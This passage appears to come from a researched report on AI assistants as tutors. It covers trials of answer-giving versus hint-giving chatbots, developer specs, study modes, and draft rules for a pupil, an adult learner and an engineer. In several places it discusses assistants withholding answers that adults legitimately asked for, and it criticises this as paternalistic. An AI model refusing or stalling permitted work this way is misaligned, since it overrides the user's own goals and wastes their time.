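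The university has not yet offered the assistant to all its students. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for the trial and co-wrote the paper. "We don't have clear findings from the study," Rice says in Palmer (2026), *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*. That seems fair. The results are weak evidence that talking to an assistant lowers grades, but they are a good reason to check what happens to quizzes, discussions and office hours when a university adds one.

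### Replies, access and everything else

These trials can seem to contradict each other partly because they tested different things. Some compared two ways of replying to a student, while others compared students who had an assistant with students who didn't. In the second kind, the result also depends on how many students use the assistant and what they would have done without it.

| Trial | What the researchers varied | What the result can show |
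|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school | A chatbot that gave answers, one that gave hints, or none, during supervised practice | Effects of access and of two designs for the chatbot |
| LearnLM in British schools | A written hint or a chat, after a wrong answer | Effect of the help, among students who had just made a mistake |
| Cognitive Tutor Algebra | A full algebra course with software, or the school's usual course | Effect of the whole course |
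| Khanmigo in Tennessee | Khan Academy with a chat available, or the usual remedial work | Effect of the whole practice program |
| University of Maryland | Courses with or without an optional assistant | Effect of offering access, including any displacement of other work |

Only the first two trials provide much evidence about how an assistant should reply. The Tennessee trial can't show that coaching fails, because students seldom used the coach and no group had a version that gave answers. The Maryland trial is even less informative about coaching, since almost every instructor left the assistant set to answer directly.

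Developers write rules for what an assistant does after it receives a message. In Tennessee, the median student sent no message in 83 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Better replies could not have helped in those sessions, though they might make students more willing to write the next time.

A learning platform can do more, because it controls the exercises as well as the chat. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) ran a one-class experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in one Tennessee district. They randomly varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. Access to the tutor improved students' accuracy on the next question, but the gains on a short test a week later were small and uncertain. The most encouraging later result came from building the tutor into the sequence of exercises,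 though those gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material from the first exercise.

A general assistant can't require a student to stop and discuss a mistake they made in a workbook or on another website. It can suggest a practice problem, but it can't set aside time for it, count it toward a grade or notice that the student never came back. It can't tell a teacher that half the class misunderstood the same idea unless the school has connected it to the students' work and allowed it to share that information.

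The setting also affects how strict the assistant can be. When an assistant refused to answer, the Maryland students could have asked another AI tool, as students at home can. This is harder in a supervised session, so a rule against giving answers is likely to produce more practice in a classroom than at home.

Still, the low use in Tennessee may not be a good guide to how people use a general assistant by choice. The schools had placed those students in remedial sessions because of their test scores, and many may not have wanted to discuss mathematics. Someone who asks an assistant why a proof works already has some reason to care about the answer, so the quality of the explanation may matter more than a timetable.

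## Writing rules for a general assistant

Before a general assistant can use any of the findings on hints and feedback, it has to work out whether someone wants to learn or only wants the task done. The tutoring systems didn't have to do this, because a school had already decided that students would use them to learn.

### Evidence about what someone wants

The best evidence is usually what the person says. Someone who writes "I'm studying for a statistics exam" has no obvious reason to lie, since the claim would get them hints rather than answers. A claim that would unlock answers, such as "I'm the teacher", deserves less trust if a school has told the assistant to withhold solutions.

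Where someone uses the assistant can be nearly as informative. A company or school can state in its system prompt who the users are. In Google Classroom, which teachers use to hand out assignments, students can open Google's assistant, Gemini, with an assignment's title, instructions and course materials already in the prompt (Google, 2026). A question asked this way is almost certainly about schoolwork.

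Age is weaker evidence of what a user wants. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that starts automatically when users give an age between 13 and 17, or when OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The software bases its estimate on people's behavior, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. Adults it misjudges can prove their identity, but a teenager who passes as an adult doesn't get the teen version. Even a correct age doesn't settle what someone wants, since a 15-year-old may be splitting a restaurant bill and a 40-year-old may be retaking algebra.

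The wording of a request can also help show what the person wants. "Why do I subtract 5 first?" comes from someone who wants to understand. A photo of a worksheet probably comes from a student, who may want either an explanation or a finished worksheet. ChatGPT for Teens has a "homework reminder" that looks for signs of a shortcut and steers the teenager toward coaching. OpenAI announced it without giving figures on its accuracy.

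Northeastern University's *Claude Learning Mode Prompt Sample* (2025) gives such a rule for a Claude project in a calculus course. Claude should tutor students who want help with a concept or problem, directly produce a summary or study guide for those who request one, and briefly ask if the request is unclear. The rule can be short because the project already belongs to a course. Outside a course, an assistant can infer little about the user from "solve 3x + 5 = 20", though the whole-number answer suggests that someone wrote the equation for a class.

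Many teenagers do want just the answer. In *AI isn't just doing students' homework. It's doing their thinking*, Fowler reports a nationally representative survey in which 70 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 63 percent said they used it to get answers instead of working them out, or about 44 percent of the whole age group. The survey counted people, not requests, so it doesn't measure how likely any one homework question is to be a request for a shortcut.

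### The cost of guessing wrong

If the assistant answers someone who wants to learn, that person loses some practice. If it hints to someone who wants only the result, it wastes their time and may seem condescending. A simple calculation shows how these costs affect the choice. Let p be the probability that the person wants to learn, A the cost of answering a learner, and B the cost of hinting to someone who isn't one. Hinting has the lower expected cost when

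p × A > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (A + B)

If giving a learner the answer is as bad as giving a non-learner only a hint, the assistant should hint only when the person is more likely than not to be a learner. If giving a learner the answer is three times as bad, it should hint whenever the probability that the person is a learner is above 25 percent.

Nobody has measured A and B, and both depend on what happens after the assistant replies. An engineer who gets a hint loses a few seconds if asking again brings the answer, but much more if they have to argue for it. Giving a learner the answer once does little harm, because the learner can try another problem, but doing it every evening for a school year could keep the learner from acquiring the skill at all.

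The assistant can also ask which kind of help the person wants. Asking makes sense when the full reply would be long, such as an essay plan or a 200-line program. For a short problem like 3x + 5 = 20, most people would take longer to answer the assistant's question than to read the solution.

### What the developers' documents ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec handles much of this by ranking those who may instruct the model. The *Model Release Notes* give the order adopted in September 2025: Root (the hard rules), System, Developer, User, Guideline (the defaults). A school that builds a tutor on the model writes its instructions at the developer level, so its instruction to give hints outranks a pupil's demand for the solution. *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the first version, illustrated this with an algebra tutor.

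When an adult uses ChatGPT directly, no school ranks above them in the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Models should follow the chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result. A model that refused to solve an adult's equation because people ought to know algebra would break this principle.

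OpenAI has added more specific guidance on dependence and on young people. The October 2025 section "Respect real-world ties" discourages language that could lead to isolation or emotional reliance. It concerns loneliness and relationships more than students losing the ability to solve problems on their own. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. The model should neither condescend to them nor treat them as adults. An August 2026 update clarified how the model should handle false premises, which matters for learners because their questions often contain the misconception that is holding them back.

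The Spec's values of human agency and faithfulness to human intent both favor giving an engineer at work a quick answer. They may conflict when a teenager at home wants to finish a worksheet, and the ranking can't resolve that conflict unless a parent or school has given an instruction.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) accepts forms of reliance on AI for tasks that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

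This test is easy to apply to the engineer, who would endorse the reliance, and to the adult who has said they are studying. It is harder to apply to a pupil who wants to be done by nine o'clock. The pupil may endorse the shortcut tonight and regret it in the exam, so Claude would have to predict which view the pupil would hold on reflection.

Askell and colleagues also warn against overprotecting people, for example by lecturing them unasked, condescending to them about their ability to make their own decisions, or watering down a task without explanation. They want Claude to be open about any help it withholds. Under this standard, a tutor may give a hint instead of a solution but shouldn't pretend that the hint is the best it can do.

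Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, partly because narrow training can have broad effects. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might come to care more about covering itself than about the person. Training a general assistant to always hint first could plausibly do similar damage. But Askell and colleagues also see a case for clear rules where people would otherwise be rewarded for manipulating the model. A school's tutor is such a case, because pupils will complain if they learn that complaining gets them the answer.

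Google takes the bluntest position, writing in *The world's information, safely explored* (2026), a short page for families, that "AI should guide learning, not give answers." The sentence introduces Gemini's tutoring mode and doesn't describe how Gemini usually behaves. An illustration in the mode's announcement, *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025), showed ordinary Gemini giving all its information on a physics homework problem at once, while the tutoring mode began with a step-by-step breakdown.

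### How the tutoring modes work

All three companies offer a tutoring mode that users can choose.

| | ChatGPT study mode | Claude's Learning skill | Gemini's Guided Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a user starts it | Selects "Study" in an ordinary chat | Installs it from a directory, then activates it in a chat | Selects it in Gemini |
| How others can set it | Parents can schedule it, and some ChatGPT Edu administrators can require it | A course project can include tutoring instructions | Google plans activities that teachers set up in Classroom |
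| Whether the user can leave | Yes, unless an administrator requires it | Yes | Yes |

ChatGPT's study mode asks what the student already knows, gives hints and checks understanding. When it launched in July 2025, it reminded a student who demanded the answer that working it out was a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, warns that the mode may still sometimes give a direct answer.

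Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in study mode. The schedule doesn't affect chats that are already open, Projects, or GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT). A teenager could therefore start a chat before Study Hours begin and keep using it. An administrator's requirement doesn't cover Projects or GPTs either.

Claude's learning mode has become harder to find. Anthropic launched it in April 2025 for users of Claude for Education and later added it to a menu for everyone, as Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reports. Anthropic is now removing that menu, according to its *Styles are moving to skills*. Users now have to open a settings page, search a directory for "Learning", install it and activate it in a conversation. They can also write the same request into their general instructions, which apply to every chat.

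Google built Gemini's Guided Learning mode on LearnLM. Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* explains that system instructions tell the model to clarify ambiguous requests and to guide students toward a homework answer. Students can easily leave the mode. In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Torney reports that the school version of Gemini wrote full essays and completed homework on request when the Youth AI Safety Institute evaluated it in January 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families.

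These modes depend heavily on instructions added to a general model. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, even that product is a collection of settings, prompts and classifiers, not a separate model. A model can follow such instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. In *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* (Weldon, 2026), an eleventh grader named Annie says ChatGPT seemed to stop using the teaching style she had requested once a chat got long. That is one student's impression, but a developer could easily test it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing study mode*, describes a plan to train the behavior directly into its main models, which might make it more consistent. It would also become more important for the model to recognize when a user isn't there to learn.

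### Does study mode improve learning?

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized experiment on study mode. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group used ordinary online resources, such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups each used a slightly different version of study mode, in sessions of about 40 minutes before each exam.

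In microeconomics, students with study mode scored roughly 15 percent higher, which would mean an average of 69 points if the comparison group had averaged 60. In neuroscience, the difference favored study mode but was too small to distinguish from zero. Technical problems had cut into some neuroscience students' study time, which may explain the weaker result. OpenAI counted everyone it had offered study mode, including those who barely used it, so the estimates don't depend on selecting keen students.

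But no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show that coaching works better than answering. The gain in microeconomics could come from having any capable AI explain the subject. The closest evidence for Guided Learning is the British trial of LearnLM, but in that trial teachers checked the AI's messages, which doesn't happen in Guided Learning.

OpenAI concluded that exam scores miss slower effects, such as changes in persistence, and is developing a set of measures to track them. Some of these use AI to grade whether a conversation followed good teaching principles. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses skepticism about a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. That skepticism is reasonable for the conversation grades, which don't measure learning directly, but the set also contains established outside tests and can include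 exam scores. A trial in Estonia with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 should help show whether the grades predict outcomes that matter.

### The dispute over defaults

People can leave a tutoring mode or never start one, so the assistant's default matters more than the mode. Some people think an assistant should protect learning unless told otherwise. They point out that a student has to choose study mode just when the answer is most tempting. Optional modes will therefore mostly reach students who were already willing to work, as the low use of optional learning software suggests. Students also may not notice the harm. In the Turkish trial, students whose chatbot gave answers did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less.

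Others object that withholding an answer from an adult who asked for it is paternalistic, because it replaces the adult's judgment about their own time with the developer's. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, described the ideal in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026): "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic." An adult may be a good judge of which skills are worth having, and someone who has used a calculator for 20 years doesn't need an assistant to reteach them long division.

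Defenders of a protective default reply that it isn't a ban, since anyone can change it with a sentence. That is a good reply if the assistant gives way at once. It is weaker if users have to turn down an offer of coaching in every new conversation, especially with a product that more than a billion people use each week, where even small annoyances add up.

The protective side also assumes that ordinary answers harm learning. They did in the Turkish mathematics classes, but not in Contractor and Reyes's essay trial. So even an assistant that is protective by default should coach people through equations but explain freely when someone asks how gene editing works.

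Withholding answers also achieves little if students can easily get them elsewhere. Laura Yeager, the principal in Weldon's article, expects students who want shortcuts to find them in other AI programs. Torney reports that the AI features in Google Search completed all 180 homework assignments the institute tried, and that neither schools nor parents can turn those features off. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* asks whether a frustrated teenager could get past the homework reminder in the same chat, in another mode or by logging out. Because students can leave a tutor so easily, it has to be useful enough that they stay.

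Much of the dispute goes away if the default depends on who has the right to set the goal. Schools decide that their pupils should learn algebra, and people don't call a teacher paternalistic for withholding the answers. Adults set their own goals. Parents have some of the school's authority over a teenager at home, and Study Hours give them a way to use it. Teenagers can also set Study Hours for themselves, which lets them decide at a calm moment how the assistant should treat them later.

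Leaving the choice to schools works only if they know about it in time to make it. In August 2026, Google turned on Gemini in Classroom by default for students of all ages. Previously, it was on by default only for those 18 and over. Administrators can turn it off, and Torney notes that the change affected only schools that had already given students access to Gemini or a related product. But several administrators told the New York Times that they learned of the change only afterward.

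The hardest case is a teenager at home whose parents have set no rules. OpenAI's approach of steering apparent requests for shortcuts toward coaching seems reasonable for practice problems if the teenager can still get a full explanation after a real attempt. It would be a poor rule to apply to every request from a teenager, because most teenagers also need to do things like split a bill or double a recipe.

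### One equation, three people

Suppose three people each send an assistant the message "solve 3x + 5 = 20": a pupil using a school's tutor, an adult who has mentioned they are studying algebra, and an engineer using a company's assistant at work. The table gives a draft rule for each.

| | Pupil | Adult who is studying | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule applies when | The school's instructions ask for coaching | The user has stated a wish to learn, and no operator has set a different policy | The deployment or conversation shows that the task is part of a job |
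| First reply | State the goal, getting 3x by itself, and ask what the pupil has tried | Suggest subtracting 5 from both sides, and mention that the full solution is available | Give x = 5 |
| Second request | Solve a similar equation in full, then ask for the first step of this one | Give the full solution, then offer one similar problem | Answer the next question just as directly |
| Stopping point | The pupil has solved and checked this equation, or has seen the solution and tried a new one | The user has the solution and has tried or declined the extra problem | The answer |

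The pupil's rule begins with the goal because students in McKendree's geometry study learned more from messages about goals than from messages about errors. Asking for an attempt also helps the assistant see where the pupil is stuck. If the pupil writes only "just tell me", the assistant could solve a different equation in full, such as 2x + 7 = 13. Subtracting 7 gives 2x = 6, so x = 3. The pupil then has an example to follow but still has to solve the assigned equation.

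If that doesn't help, the assistant gives the line 3x = 15 and asks for the last step. If the pupil is still stuck, it explains why x = 5 and sets one new equation, such as 4x + 3 = 27. The pupil then sees the answer, as with a bottom-out hint in a Cognitive Tutor. If a school forbids this, the assistant should say that the school has asked it not to give full solutions, and suggest asking the teacher.

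The rule also has to cover when to stop coaching, which LearnLM was often slow to do. Once the pupil has found that x = 5 and checked that 3 × 5 + 5 = 20, the assistant should confirm the answer and let the pupil move on.

The assistant should give the adult a hint first because they asked to learn, but the goal is theirs and they can change their mind without giving a reason. If they ask again, it should give the whole solution, without a reminder about the value of effort: subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, then divide by 3. If the adult turns down the practice problem, the assistant shouldn't offer another in that conversation unless they bring it up. Someone who wants a stricter coach can ask for one in advance, for example by telling the assistant to hold back solutions until they have tried twice.

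The assistant gives the engineer only the answer, x = 5. If the engineer asks how to solve such equations on their own, they have said they want to learn, so the assistant follows the rule for adult learners.

When a request comes from an adult's account with no context, the assistant should give the engineer's answer plus one line of working, which a learner can study and an engineer can skip in a second. When the same message comes from a teenager's account during Study Hours, the assistant should give the pupil's first reply.

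These rules need an order of priority because their conditions can overlap. If a pupil using the school's tutor claims to be an engineer, the school's instruction should still apply, because it outranks the user's and because the school can give its staff separate accounts. If an engineer mentions taking an evening class, the assistant shouldn't treat every calculation they do at work as a lesson.

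### Testing the rules

The developer should first check whether the model follows the rules. The simplest test changes only the context. The developer sends "solve 3x + 5 = 20" hundreds of times each with the school's instructions, after a remark about studying, and in a workplace assistant. The developer should report answers given too early to learners separately from hints given to people at work, because in a single score, a model that coached everyone could look as good as one that coached nobody.

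The developer needs several hundred runs because the model's replies vary. If the model makes no mistakes in n independent runs, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 3/n. With 300 clean runs, that limit is 1 percent, which could still mean many mistakes a day in a large school district.

The test should then get harder, and it can use scripted pupils who press for the answer, as Pisan's tests did. Testers should make the same request at the start of a chat and again after 50 messages, to see whether the teaching style fades as Annie noticed. They should also try the ways around the teaching style that Common Sense Media asks about, including switching modes and using the assistant while logged out.

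Passing these tests would show that the model follows the rules, but not that it correctly identifies what users want. To check this, the developer could ask a random sample of users, right after a conversation, whether they had wanted to learn or just to get a result. Comparing their replies with the assistant's behavior would show roughly how often it makes each kind of mistake. The replies would also provide an estimate of p for different kinds of request, which the cost calculation needs.

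The pupil's rule also includes the claim that pupils learn more from coaching than from being given answers. A trial like the one Pisan plans would test this by comparing pupils' delayed test scores when the assistant may give full solutions and when it may not. The analysis should include pupils who left the coach for another chatbot, because a rule that drives pupils away has failed even if it works for those who stay.

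Such a trial would need roughly 700 pupils in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations, about what the Python course in Taipei achieved. It would need more if it assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils.

Anthropic's standard suggests another measure for adult learners. Researchers could randomly give adults who say they are studying either a hint or a full solution, test them a week later, and then ask which they wish they had received. The adults would know by then how much they remembered, so their opinion would be more considered than a rating given right after the chat.

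In the engineer's case, the developer can measure how long it takes to get a usable answer and how often people repeat a request. If they regularly have to ask twice, that would mean the assistant is coaching people who never wanted it. If pupils with the coaching assistant did no better on the delayed test than pupils who could get full solutions, the school would have little reason to keep a rule that makes homework take longer.
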